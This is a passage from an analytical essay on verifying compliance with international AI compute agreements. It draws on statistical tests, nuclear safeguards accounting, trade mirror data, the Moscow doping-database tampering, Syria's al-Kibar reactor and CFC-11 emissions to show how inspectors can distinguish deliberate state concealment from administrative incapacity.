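Here $k$ is the cost of trying to arm for one period, $\lambda$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and $\tau$ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt by its own means. $S$ is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, which the rival can use to reward compliance. $G$ is how much better off the cheat would be if it were newly armed than if it were punished, and $\delta$ is the weight both sides give to the next period. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

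As an invented example, suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, with $\delta=0.9$, $\lambda=0.1$, $k=0.05$, $G=5$ and $S=0.5$. The expected gain from cheating is then 0.40, and the deal holds only if $\tau$ is at least 88 percent. If satellites and spies cannot reach that level, the rival needs inspectors. But the deal is worth at most 0.5 to the rival, so if the inspectors' discoveries raise the value of an attack by more than 0.5, the rival does better by attacking. A state that foresees this will refuse inspection even if it does not intend to arm.

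Coe and Vaynman find this motive in several periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful arms limits of that period covered large warships, which states could count through espionage. Coe and Vaynman also attribute Iraq's obstruction to this motive, because Iraq feared American attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

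Data centres contain similar secrets. A training run produces model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. The layout of the chips and their connections may show a competitor how a developer trains at scale, or an enemy what to bomb. Inspectors might also learn which military services use the site. Refusing an unrestricted search is therefore weak evidence of a breach, as is refusing to hand over a military cluster's logs.

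### Refusing a check that reveals little

Inspectors can get better evidence by asking for less access. Under managed access, the host limits what inspectors see to protect its secrets, but still lets them check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to settle their concerns by other means.

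A chip count could work the same way. The host would cover the screens and cabling, and inspectors would pick server racks at random and read only the serial numbers. If 5 percent of the racks contain undeclared chips, inspectors who look inside 60 racks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such rack.

As an invented example, suppose 90 percent of states hiding chips would refuse an open-ended search, as would 60 percent of states that had only lost track of theirs. A refusal would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise a 20 percent suspicion of concealment to 27 percent. If 70 percent of the hiding states and only 7 percent of the disorganised ones would refuse the covered count, the ratio would be 10 and the suspicion would rise to 71 percent. Inspectors can often improve the ratio by removing the host's good reasons to refuse. They should still ask a host why it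 refuses, because some governments may regard even the location of a military cluster as a secret.

The equivalent for computation is a confidentiality-preserving check, in which a device or a jointly trusted computer examines sensitive data and releases only the answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that show roughly where they are by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. This may reveal only a general location, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reply. The paper also proposes restricting the data that can pass between groups of chips, so that they can still run a finished model but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the restriction, but would not have to read any code.

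*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that monitoring devices send readings of network traffic and power use to a secure computer. The computer would compare the readings with the declared work and could repeat part of that work.

In 2026 these are mostly proposals and components, and no international inspectorate has a working system to offer. Besides chip counts and cameras, the most readily available methods are whistleblower programmes and interviews, which Baker and colleagues think would need relatively little preparation. Some security features that could support verification are already common in AI chips. But Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices have yet to be built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart thought in late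 2024 that developers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor within two years, but that most of their other methods needed years of research.

A government that refuses to connect foreign monitoring equipment to its clusters in 2026 has a reasonable excuse, because nobody can yet show that the equipment wouldn't leak the government's secrets. The government has less excuse for refusing a covered chip count.

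A refusal can be more informative when the agreement requires access. The IAEA had asked to see both the Kalaye workshop and the South Korean laser centre as voluntary acts of transparency, so each government had a legal ground for refusing. Goldschmidt lists obstruction of inspectors among the clear cases of noncompliance, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation. If members had agreed in advance to covered counts at a day's notice, a host that refused one would be in breach whatever its motive. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the host was hiding chips, but it could not claim that they had no right to request the count.

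## Errors that favour the violator

Inspectors can compare their count of covered hardware with each site's declaration, but the two will rarely match exactly. A careless clerk may overlook a rack, which makes the declaration too low, or enter a delivery twice, which makes it too high. Someone who falsifies declarations to evade a cap on compute wants them all to be too low.

Under other rules, the errors that favour a violator may run in the opposite direction. For example, an operator that has illegally sold its chips keeps declaring chips it no longer has. Inspectors should therefore write down which direction they would find suspicious before they compare any figures, because afterwards they could think of a motive for almost any pattern.

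Arithmetic can sometimes rule out an innocent explanation. The ministry with 9,000 missing chips blamed scrapping, sales and transfers between sites. A badly recorded transfer leaves one site with fewer chips than its records show and another with more, so it cannot change the national total. If inspectors have counted the chips at every site, the ministry has to account for all 9,000 through scrapping and sales.

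### Two tests on a chip register

Suppose inspectors visit 12 sites in a country with a cap, and 11 of them turn out to hold more chips than they declared. With the sign test, inspectors work out how often this would happen if errors were even-handed and independent. Even-handed means that each site is as likely to over-report as to under-report. Independent means that an error at one site makes an error in the same direction no more likely at the others. The 12 sites then have $2^{12}=4{,}096$ equally likely combinations of over- and under-reporting. Twelve of these contain exactly 11 under-reports and one contains 12, so the probability of a result at least this lopsided is

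$$P=\frac{12+1}{4096}=\frac{13}{4096}\approx 0.003$$

or about 1 in 315. Inspectors who had not chosen a direction in advance would have to double it.

The sign test uses only the direction of each error, so inspectors need a second test for size. Suppose an honest declaration typically differs from the true number by about 100 chips, which is its standard error, and the 12 sites together declare 1,500 chips too few. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the total is $100\times\sqrt{12}\approx 346$ chips, and the shortfall is $1{,}500/346\approx 4.3$ standard errors. If honest errors follow a bell curve, they would produce a shortfall that large about once in 130,000 tries. The average shortfall is only 125 chips per site, so each declaration could look normal on its own.

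A falsifier who knows about one test can prepare for it. If six sites each declare 5 chips too many and the other six each declare 255 too few, the sign test shows an even split, but the declared total is still 1,500 chips short.

Neither result holds if the sites share a fault. Suppose all 12 use the same inventory program, which skips any server that is switched off when it runs. Every site will then tend to under-report for the same reason. The chance that all 12 declarations are too low becomes the chance that one programming error lowers the count instead of raising it, which might be 1 in 2. In the size test, shared errors add up instead of cancelling, so the standard error of the total rises to 1,200 chips. The shortfall is then only 1.25 standard errors, and honest mistakes would exceed that about one time in ten.

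Errors needn't move in lockstep to do damage. For $n$ sites with a standard error of $\sigma$ each and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the standard error of the total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

With a correlation of only 0.2, this comes to 620 chips, and the shortfall drops from 4.3 standard errors to 2.4.

The possibility of a shared fault also limits the likelihood ratio. If a concealing state had a 90 percent chance of under-reporting at each site, it would produce exactly 11 under-reports 38 percent of the time. Even-handed, independent errors would do so 0.3 percent of the time, so the ratio is almost 130. But if a quarter of badly run registers use a faulty program that also makes 90 percent of sites under-report, the probability under capacity failure rises to nearly 10 percent. The ratio then falls to about 4, the value that the inspectors in the earlier example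 gave to lopsided errors. The inspectors could check for such a fault by running the program on racks whose contents they had already counted. If it works properly, the ratio rises again and the innocent explanation becomes much less plausible. If it skips servers, they can correct the declarations and repeat both tests.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with uranium and plutonium. They start from a plant's opening inventory, add what it received and subtract what it shipped. The difference between this book figure and what is physically there at the end is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

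$$\mathrm{MUF}=(PB+X-Y)-PE$$

Here $PB$ is the opening physical inventory, $X$ the additions, $Y$ the removals and $PE$ the closing physical inventory.

The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* distinguishes countable items from bulk material. For items such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other figure, although the cause may be an accounting mistake. At a plant that processes powders or liquids, some discrepancy is normal because every measurement is uncertain. Inspectors combine the uncertainties of all four quantities and compare the discrepancy with the combined figure. Chips are items, so a MUF of 9,000 should be explained. The size of a training run is more like bulk material, because estimates of training compute are also uncertain.

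The plant's operator supplies the figures used to calculate MUF, so an operator who has removed 4 kilograms of plutonium can balance the books by overstating the closing inventory by the same amount. Inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of items and scale up the differences from the operator's figures to obtain a statistic called $D$. *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification* describes a pair of tests in which inspectors first check whether the operator's data differ significantly from their own, then use the operator's data for the material balance only if the difference isn't significant. They can also subtract $D$ from MUF to estimate the loss, corrected by their own measurements.

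Suppose a store has 200 containers, each declared to hold 2 kilograms, and the operator reports a MUF of 0.5 kilograms. Inspectors weigh 20 containers and find that they average 0.02 kilograms less than declared, so the whole store probably holds about 4 kilograms less. Closing inventory is subtracted in the balance, so $D$ is −4 kilograms and MUF minus $D$ is 4.5 kilograms.

An operator could remove the same 4 kilograms by emptying two containers. A random sample of 20 would miss both 81 percent of the time, and $D$ would be close to zero. About 18 percent of the time it would include exactly one, and the estimate would scale up to 20 kilograms. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that falsification inflates the standard deviations of $D$ and of MUF minus $D$ because sampling is random. With chips, inspectors should look at how the errors are distributed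 as well as their total. A few missing serial numbers in every room suggest poor scanning, whereas one empty rack with a full set of serial numbers in the records is suspicious by itself.

A patient violator may take a little at a time. Another Los Alamos study, *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, adapts the statistic to a series of balances so that inspectors can detect falsification spread over a long period. The size test works on the same principle. A monthly discrepancy of half a standard error is unremarkable, but if the errors are independent, the total over 36 such months is 3 times its own standard error.

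### Taxes and missing imports

Governments don't usually let anyone remeasure their trade, but each shipment should appear in two countries' records. Analysts who use mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. If importers hide goods to avoid tax, the importing country's figure should be too low.

Honest bookkeeping also creates one-sided gaps. Exporting countries usually record what goods are worth when they leave, while importing countries usually add freight and insurance. Two customs services may classify the same product differently. When goods pass through a third country, one side may record them by where they were last loaded and the other by where they were made. These differences don't cancel out over many shipments, and more data makes them look more significant. This is a reason for caution about gaps such as the one between Malaysian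 and Chinese records of trade in servers.

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, avoided the problem by comparing Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. They tested whether the gap grew with the Chinese tax on each product. Their main sample covered 1,663 products in 1998. They measured the gap as the logarithm of reported exports minus the logarithm of reported imports, and the tax as the tariff plus value-added tax. When the tax was one percentage point higher, the gap was about 3 percent larger.

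On average, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as its own exports to China, the opposite of what evasion would produce. Fisman and Wei attribute this to goods from elsewhere, such as Taiwan, that travelled through Hong Kong and that Chinese customs mistook for Hong Kong products. An analyst who looked only at the direction of the average gap would have seen no sign of evasion. But the same tax applied whichever origin customs recorded, so importers gained nothing from the confusion, and there was no reason for it to be worse for highly taxed products. It could therefore shift the average gap without creating a link between the gap and the tax.

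Other comparisons in the study support the tax explanation:

- Importers seem to have relabelled goods. For a given tax on a product, the gap was larger when similar products had lower taxes.
- Some imports were exempt from tariffs. Where a product was fully exempt, the estimates imply that a higher official rate had no effect on the gap.
- In 1996, tax rates within furniture categories differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap was 64 percent higher for the most heavily taxed types than for the least taxed. China made furniture rates uniform in 1997, and the difference shrank to about 3 percent.

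The furniture case is an anecdote, as Fisman and Wei acknowledge, but it is hard to explain by bad record-keeping, because customs officers did not get better at identifying chairs when the rates changed. The result for exempt goods also helps distinguish evasion from bad record-keeping, because an importer who owes no tariff has little reason to lie.

The study is much weaker evidence about any particular product. Even after Fisman and Wei averaged the gaps at each tax rate to reduce noise, the tax accounted for only 23 to 30 percent of the remaining variation, so a large gap for one product could easily have an innocent cause. The pattern also shows that importers gained at the Chinese treasury's expense, but not that the state was involved.

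### Growth figures and night-time lights

Governments may also falsify figures upwards. Economic growth makes a government look competent, and few outsiders can recalculate it, but outsiders can see how much light a country gives off at night. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) developed a method for supplementing official growth figures with satellite measurements of this light to correct for weak statistics, particularly in countries with poor national accounts.

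Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite records of night-time lights to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. Lights rise with economic activity, and according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, governments can hardly manipulate what satellites record. Martinez found that when lights grow by a given percentage, reported GDP rises more in autocracies than in democracies. He concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

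The result might instead reflect weaker statistical offices in autocracies. Careless statisticians would make the growth figures noisier, but they might also bias them, for instance by counting new factories and missing shops that close. The relationship between light and output could also differ for reasons unrelated to statistics, such as how many households have electricity. Martinez's 2018 draft reports that differences in statistical capacity, economic structure, urbanisation and electrification do not explain the result. Such checks can only cover what someone has measured, and scores for statistical capacity are rough.

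The timing of the exaggeration is harder to explain by weak statistical offices. According to the draft, the exaggeration is greater in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stops being eligible for foreign aid. A government that receives aid because it is poor has a reason not to look richer, and it loses that reason when the aid ends. Tight budgets might make a statistical office less accurate in a bad year, but it is less clear why the office would also be less accurate before an election.

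In a CESifo working paper that also uses night-time lights, Chan and co-authors find that democratic governments over-report growth too. They also find that an overstatement of about 1 percent precedes a 0.5 percent rise in voters' support for the incumbent. If democracies do exaggerate, the 35 percent figure measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies, and autocracies' total exaggeration is larger. The figure is also an average over many countries, so it cannot show that a particular autocracy falsified its figures in a particular year.

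### Looking where there is nothing to gain

Honest omissions are likely to be common in chip declarations, because a tired clerk is more likely to miss a chip than to invent one. A form that asks for chips "in service" will leave out spares, and a landlord may assume that his tenants have declared their own machines. Inspectors therefore shouldn't expect overcounts to be as common as undercounts. To draw the comparison that makes both studies persuasive, they should measure the bias for equipment that nobody has a reason to hide.

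Suppose the same clerks use the same software to record AI chips, which count towards the cap, and ordinary office servers, which don't. If they under-report the AI chips by 12 percent and the servers by 11 percent, carelessness explains nearly all of the AI chip error. If they under-report the servers by only 1 percent instead, about 11 percentage points of the AI chip error need another explanation. The comparison works only if both kinds of equipment are equally hard to record. AI chips may be newer, move more often and belong to tenants more often, any of which could produce a larger honest error.

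Inspectors can also compare the register with a declaration that gives the operator the opposite incentive. If a state subsidises electricity according to the number of chips a site runs, the operator has a reason to report fewer chips to the register and more to the energy ministry. A faulty inventory program should lower both figures. If an operator declares 4,000 chips to the register and 5,000 to the ministry for the same day, the software isn't the whole problem, unless the two forms define a chip differently.

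A violator who expects such checks can easily under-report the office servers as well, which would make the bias look like general carelessness. But this would also create more false records, which inspectors could check against invoices from companies that sell ordinary servers and have no part in the deception.

### Two copies of the Moscow laboratory's database

Deletions can favour the violator as clearly as false entries. An investigation commissioned by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in sport, found that the Moscow laboratory was reporting positive samples as clean. WADA wanted the laboratory's database so that it could pursue the athletes involved. WADA (2021) recounts that the Russian authorities refused access for years, saying that a criminal investigation had sealed the data. In September 2018 WADA reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA,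 on condition that WADA receive an authentic copy of the data, which its experts made in January 2019.

WADA could compare them with an earlier copy of the database, covering samples from 2012 to August 2015, which a whistleblower had supplied in October 2017. In a November 2019 statement reposted by the Sports Integrity Initiative, a news site, WADA said that the two copies matched in many respects but that hundreds of presumptive positive findings had disappeared from the later one. A finding is presumptive when a first test looks suspicious but the laboratory has not yet confirmed the result.

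The Sports Integrity Initiative's *Moscow LIMS manipulation* (2019) gives figures from WADA's report. The whistleblower's copy contained positive findings for 245 samples, and those findings were missing from the 2019 copy. Someone had also deleted PDF files of test results. Of the 133 deleted files that concerned doping samples, 121 reported presumptive findings for steroids. The deletions look very one-sided, but their weight as evidence depends on how many of the surviving PDFs also reported positives. If the laboratory mostly produced PDFs for suspicious samples, a random loss would also have removed mostly positives.

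One group of samples avoids this difficulty because every record in it was positive. Investigators suspected that the laboratory had tested athletes repeatedly in 2012 to see how long steroids took to leave their bodies. The whistleblower's copy contained 55 presumptive findings from these tests, 38 of which WADA's investigators had already published. In the 2019 copy, exactly those 38 were missing and the 17 unpublished ones remained. If a fault had erased 38 of the 55 at random, the chance of losing exactly the published ones would be about 1 in 68 trillion. A damaged disk can lose a whole batch of neighbouring records, but that would explain the gap only if the published findings formed such a batch. WADA's report suggested that someone might have used the published list to decide what to delete.

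The laboratory's internal messages had also changed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport recounts in *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) that experts found three altered messages, ten that appeared only in the 2019 copy and 25 that had disappeared from it. WADA argued that the changes incriminated Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director and the main witness against the Russian authorities, in a scheme to extort money from athletes. The missing messages implicated a laboratory employee who had testified against him.

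RUSADA gave a capacity explanation, blaming routine operations and system instabilities, and maintained that no test results from the relevant period had changed. The laboratory's system administrator admitted that he had deleted files and set the system's clock back to 2015, but called this maintenance. RUSADA also objected that nobody could verify the whistleblower's copy. This objection was serious because comparing two copies cannot by itself show which one is false.

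The experts recovered fragments of deleted files from the disks they had copied in Moscow. These contained the original wording of the three altered messages, which matched the whistleblower's version. RUSADA's own expert could not explain the match unless the whistleblower's copy was genuine. The arbitrators found deliberate manipulation, and said that WADA had proved enough of it to establish a breach without relying on the whistleblower's copy.

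The Investigative Committee of Russia, the police body that controlled the laboratory, maintained that the data were authentic and said that former managers had entered the database remotely from the United States and Germany in 2015 and 2016. But the Court of Arbitration for Sport noted that the last recorded remote access was in June 2016, whereas the experts dated the changes in the messages to between November 2018 and January 2019. RUSADA (2021) called the findings "flawed and one-sided" but did not appeal.

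WADA had made RUSADA responsible for delivering an authentic copy of the data, even if someone else interfered with it, and did not accuse RUSADA of altering the data. The arbitrators upheld that rule because a government could otherwise tamper with the data and escape penalties. They also found that senior levels of the Russian government were involved. The manipulation still achieved part of its purpose. According to the WADA committee's report, quoted by TASS, the records of 116 athletes under suspicion differed materially between the copies, and missing files hampered the cases of another 29.

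WADA could make the comparison only because someone had risked taking a copy. Members of a compute agreement could secure one in advance by requiring every operator to deposit a sealed copy of its chip register and activity logs with a trusted third party each month. Operators who regard those records as secret could instead deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file is altered. Inspectors could use the hash to tell that a record had changed, but not how. With a full copy, they could list every later correction and check whether the ones made after they asked for access all reduced the recorded number of chips.

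## Concealment beyond a state's ordinary competence

Suppose inspectors find 3,000 of the 9,000 missing chips running in a building disguised as a cold store. The ministry still says that its four clerks, using a spreadsheet, could not keep up. Understaffing may explain the state of the register, but it does not explain why someone disguised the building.

If an activity stayed hidden because people carried out tasks at least as difficult as routine ones the state cannot manage, then a general lack of capacity does not explain why that activity went unreported. But bad administration may still explain why the other 6,000 chips went unreported, and whoever disguised the building may have been hiding it from the ministry too.

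An invented example separates the two questions. Inspectors start with an 80 percent probability that nobody is hiding anything, a 10 percent probability that private smugglers are, and a 10 percent probability that a state agency is. They expect to find a building like this in 1 percent of cases of mere disorder, perhaps because an operator rented an old cold store, and in 30 percent of cases of hiding, whether by smugglers or the state. They then learn that soldiers guarded the building, which they think is ten times as likely if a state agency was responsible.

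| Explanation | At the start | After finding the building | After learning of the guards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disorder only | 80 percent | 12 percent | 2 percent |
| Private smugglers | 10 percent | 44 percent | 9 percent |
| A state agency | 10 percent | 44 percent | 89 percent |

The disguise makes it very likely that somebody hid the chips, but it doesn't help distinguish the smugglers from the agency, whereas the guards do. The likelihood ratio for the disguise is 30, far above the 2 that inspectors gave to unusual skill in the earlier example. A ratio of 2 suits more ambiguous signs, such as one immaculate file in a chaotic archive.

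### Choosing a baseline

Inspectors need a baseline to say that a state hid something with unusual skill. Customs, licensing and official statistics are convenient baselines because outsiders can see how well the state handles them. They also resemble keeping a chip register, because they all involve tracking things that belong to other people.

Customs enforcement is a different kind of task from hiding a building. A customs service has to process thousands of shipments a day at dozens of crossings, with whatever staff it can afford. Hiding one building is a single project, and a government can give it its best engineers and all the money it needs. Many states with very poor customs services can build a dam. A fairer baseline would therefore include other high-priority, one-off projects. If the state usually botches those as well, a well-hidden data centre is harder to explain by its ordinary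 competence.

Inspectors then have to rate the concealment. It is better to judge it by how many separate traces someone had to deal with, and by whether the result misled experts who were looking for those traces. How long the concealment lasted is a less reliable measure, because a secret may last simply because nobody was looking. In a country with a censored press, keeping a project out of the newspapers takes no special skill.

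### The reactor near Deir ez-Zor

Syria probably began building a nuclear reactor in 2001 at al-Kibar, a site near the Euphrates in its eastern desert. It did not declare the reactor to the IAEA. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, shortly before it could have started operating.

*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how Syria disguised the reactor. After finishing the main hall, the builders added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid an outline much like that of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. U.S. analysts noticed the building only after reports in 2005 directed them to the region, and they still could not tell what it was for. They became certain of its purpose in the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs taken inside.

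According to a news report reproduced in *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), Albright and Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security wrote that Syrian engineers had gone to "astonishing lengths" to hide the building's cooling, ventilation and power lines. The disguise misled experts, including Acton, who admits in *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) that he had been telling people the building could not be a reactor close to completion because it had no ventilation stack.

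Not every missing feature was a disguise, though. Albright and Brannan counted the lack of cooling towers as concealment, but Acton points out that a reactor beside a large river can do without them. Once analysts know that a building is a reactor, they may assume that any departure from the usual design was meant to deceive. The false roof and outer walls are better evidence of concealment, because they changed the building's outline and the reactor didn't need them. The missing stack is also hard to explain as ordinary engineering. A stack carries slightly radioactive gas away from the ground, so leaving it out would have put the reactor's workers at risk. American experts thought the Syrians might have planned to extend a small stack through the roof once the reactor was running.

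Syria's ordinary administration was poor by comparison. For its first Logistics Performance Index, presented in *Connecting to Compete* (Arvis, Mustra et al., 2007), the World Bank asked freight companies how well goods moved through each country. Syria ranked 135th of 150 overall and 108th for customs (Zawya, 2007). But freight companies' ratings are weak evidence of whether the government could disguise a building with a false roof.

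Syria's known nuclear work is a closer match. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* says that Syrian projects to turn uranium into reactor fuel had never got beyond laboratory scale, for lack of money. When reporters at the 2008 briefing asked where the fuel for al-Kibar would have come from, the officials had no answer they could share. Eighteen years later, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, the IAEA confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and reported that a plant inside the country had made the reactor's fuel. The hidden programme had therefore made fuel on an industrial scale, which the known programme supposedly could not afford to do.

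It is less clear whose skill this was. The American officials said that North Korean nuclear specialists had probably been working with senior Syrians since 1997, and that no other country had built this type of reactor in 35 years. At the time of the strike, they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping at the site itself, though later events raised that confidence. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Arab News) reports that in September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further. The British government still wanted to know where the material had come from, according to *Syria*, its statement to the IAEA's Board (Farrey, 2026).

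If much of the expertise behind al-Kibar was North Korean, the reactor is a poor measure of what Syrian officials could do unaided. But incapacity still doesn't excuse Syria's failure to declare it, because a government that buys expertise for a secret reactor could also have bought help with its declarations, and the IAEA would have provided that help for free.

### Clearing the site

After the air strike, the Syrians covered the wreckage with tarpaulins and did much of the work at night. They blew up the rest of the building on 10 October, had buried the remains by the end of the month, and later put a new building on top. The work was fast but not especially skilful, because the demolition exposed heavy concrete structures whose layout matched the photographs from inside the reactor.

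IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008. The agency's Board later complained that Syria had since refused to discuss the site in substance and had not cooperated with requests for more information and for access to other places (IAEA, 2011). In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, but it could not assess three other locations (IAEA, 2012). Clearing the site had therefore deprived the agency of information without preventing a finding. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in noncompliance.

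Under President Assad, Syria denied that there had been a reactor and never claimed that it was unable to report one. Events after his fall in December 2024 show that the silence had little to do with a lack of administrative capacity. The new government told the IAEA about the hidden uranium in a letter of 17 July 2026. Inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). By 1 September Syria had supplied the accounting reports and design information that its previous government had withheld, and on 9 September the IAEA Board unanimously ended the finding of noncompliance, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported. As in Iran in 2003, the change came too fast for better administration to explain it, especially in a country recovering from a long civil war. The new rulers also had a strong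 reason to be open, since the blame fell on the previous government.

Confirming that the building was a reactor did not establish its purpose. Grossi said its design was very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons, but that "intentions cannot be judged". In 2008 the American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no other parts of such a programme.

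In this case, the disguise worked until 2007, so analysts saw an ordinary building and no sign of unusual skill. Inspectors can use evidence of unusual skill in concealment to decide who was behind a breach they have already found, but it will seldom lead them to one.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas once used to make insulating foam. Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end its production by 2010, after which its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen steadily. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. The most likely cause was unreported new production.

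*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced the gas using measuring stations in South Korea and Japan. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The stations were not sensitive enough to emissions from most other parts of the world to locate the remainder.

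The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam businesses. In *Blowing It* (2018), it reported that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The report also described small, easily moved production plants and local officials who warned a factory before city inspectors arrived. Chinese authorities found illegal producers too, but seized far less CFC-11 than the atmospheric measurements implied.

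The foam makers needed little skill to hide their use of CFC-11, even though outsiders took about six years to notice the new emissions, roughly as long as they took to identify the reactor at al-Kibar. A factory that gets a telephone call before each inspection only has to shut for the day. China's government also does much harder things than inspect chemical plants, so the hiding was less competent than the state's ordinary administration, whereas this signature requires it to be more competent.

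Weak local enforcement, with some local officials tolerating the breach, fits these facts better than a plan directed from Beijing. Dozens of small firms could save money on foam without central direction. But the lack of skill does not rule out that the central government also tolerated the breach, because doing so would have required no skill.

The later fall in emissions suggests that the Chinese authorities could reduce the breach when they wanted to. Montzka and colleagues (2021) reported that global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to the average for 2008–2012. Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to roughly their earlier level. These declines followed international publicity and a Chinese enforcement campaign. Atmospheric measurements cannot show whether the authorities had previously been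 unaware of the production or uninterested in stopping it.

### Able agencies in weak states

Comparing a piece of concealment with a state's average performance assumes that the average predicts how each part of the state performs. In *Patchwork Leviathan*, McDonnell (2020) studied agencies that work well inside governments that mostly do not. Her main cases are in Ghana, and she compares them with others, such as Nigeria's food and drug regulator. She argues that these pockets of effectiveness form where able, committed people gather and have enough discretion to choose their colleagues and decide how they work.

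Suppose outsiders rate the competence of a state's agencies from 1 to 10, and the average is 3, but its signals-intelligence service rates 8. A data centre hidden with a skill of 8 would be surprising given the average, but not given that service's rating. Inspectors should therefore also ask which agencies, if any, could have hidden it. A short list of suspected agencies is more useful to them than a general impression that the state is hiding its competence.

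Such an agency weakens any claim that the orders came from the country's leaders, because the discretion that lets it do good work may also let it act alone. South Korea's government said that its laser institute enriched uranium without approval from anyone above the institute's president. The agencies McDonnell studied served the public openly, and secret ones may depend more closely on the ruler, so inspectors would have to establish the chain of command in each case.

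Private smugglers could also be responsible for the concealment. They can pay more than a customs service does, hire its former employees, and choose the weakest port, while officials must guard every port. We would expect skilled smugglers to succeed in a weak state. In the Supermicro case, an American prosecution over diverted AI servers, the alleged deception included showing auditors dummy servers, which can be made without a government's help.

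### Whose skill was it?

Knowing whom a disguise was meant to fool can help identify who made it. The false roof at al-Kibar was useful mainly against satellites, which the Syrian police did not have. If the cold store's owners instead sent false returns to the local tax office, they were probably afraid of local officials, which suggests they were smugglers. This is not decisive, because a secret agency may also deceive other parts of its own government.

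Stronger evidence of state involvement comes from powers and documents that only a state has. Soldiers may guard the building, or customs may let its deliveries through under a military exemption. The operator may hold genuine licences that contain false information, or know the inspectors' route before it is public. The deletions at the Moscow laboratory implicated officials partly because a state investigative body controlled the premises.

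A bribe can buy some of these things. A genuine stamp on a false transfer paper may mean only that one clerk was bribed, and a tip-off may come from a single phone call, as it did for the foam makers. Bribing several ministries at once is much harder. Al-Kibar needed land, river water, cargo from North Korea, dealings with a foreign nuclear establishment and, after the bombing, a large demolition and a diplomatic denial. No private party in Syria could have arranged all of that without the government's knowledge.

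If inspectors still cannot tell concealment from weak enforcement, they can ask the government to use its powers against whoever hid the chips, for example by seizing the building, questioning the electricity supplier and letting inspectors see the ownership records. Failing to investigate would count against the government, as it did against Albania in the Corfu Channel case. If the government has the police to investigate but leaves the owners alone, it has at least tolerated the concealment since inspectors told it about the building.

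## Breaches clustered at valuable capabilities

To check for the fourth signature, inspectors need only a list of the rules a state has broken and a decision, made beforehand, about which rules matter most. This takes less expertise and guesswork than judging how skilfully a building was disguised. A government short of staff and money will probably fail to meet all kinds of obligations, most often the difficult ones. One that cheats for advantage will break the few rules that prevent it from getting something it wants, and can keep the rest scrupulously.

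In an invented example, an agreement has 40 obligations. Before any inspections, the members mark 10 as strategic, such as declaring the most powerful chips and giving notice of certain training runs. The other 30 cover matters like staffing reports and declarations of obsolete chips. Inspectors then find that a state has breached 8 obligations, 7 of them strategic. If breaches fell at random, the inspectors would expect only 2 of the 8 to be strategic.

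The hypergeometric distribution gives the chance of a result at least this lopsided. It counts the possible sets of 8 breaches and asks how many contain 7 or 8 strategic ones:

$$P=\frac{\binom{10}{7}\binom{30}{1}+\binom{10}{8}\binom{30}{0}}{\binom{40}{8}}=\frac{3{,}600+45}{76{,}904{,}685}\approx\frac{1}{21{,}000}$$

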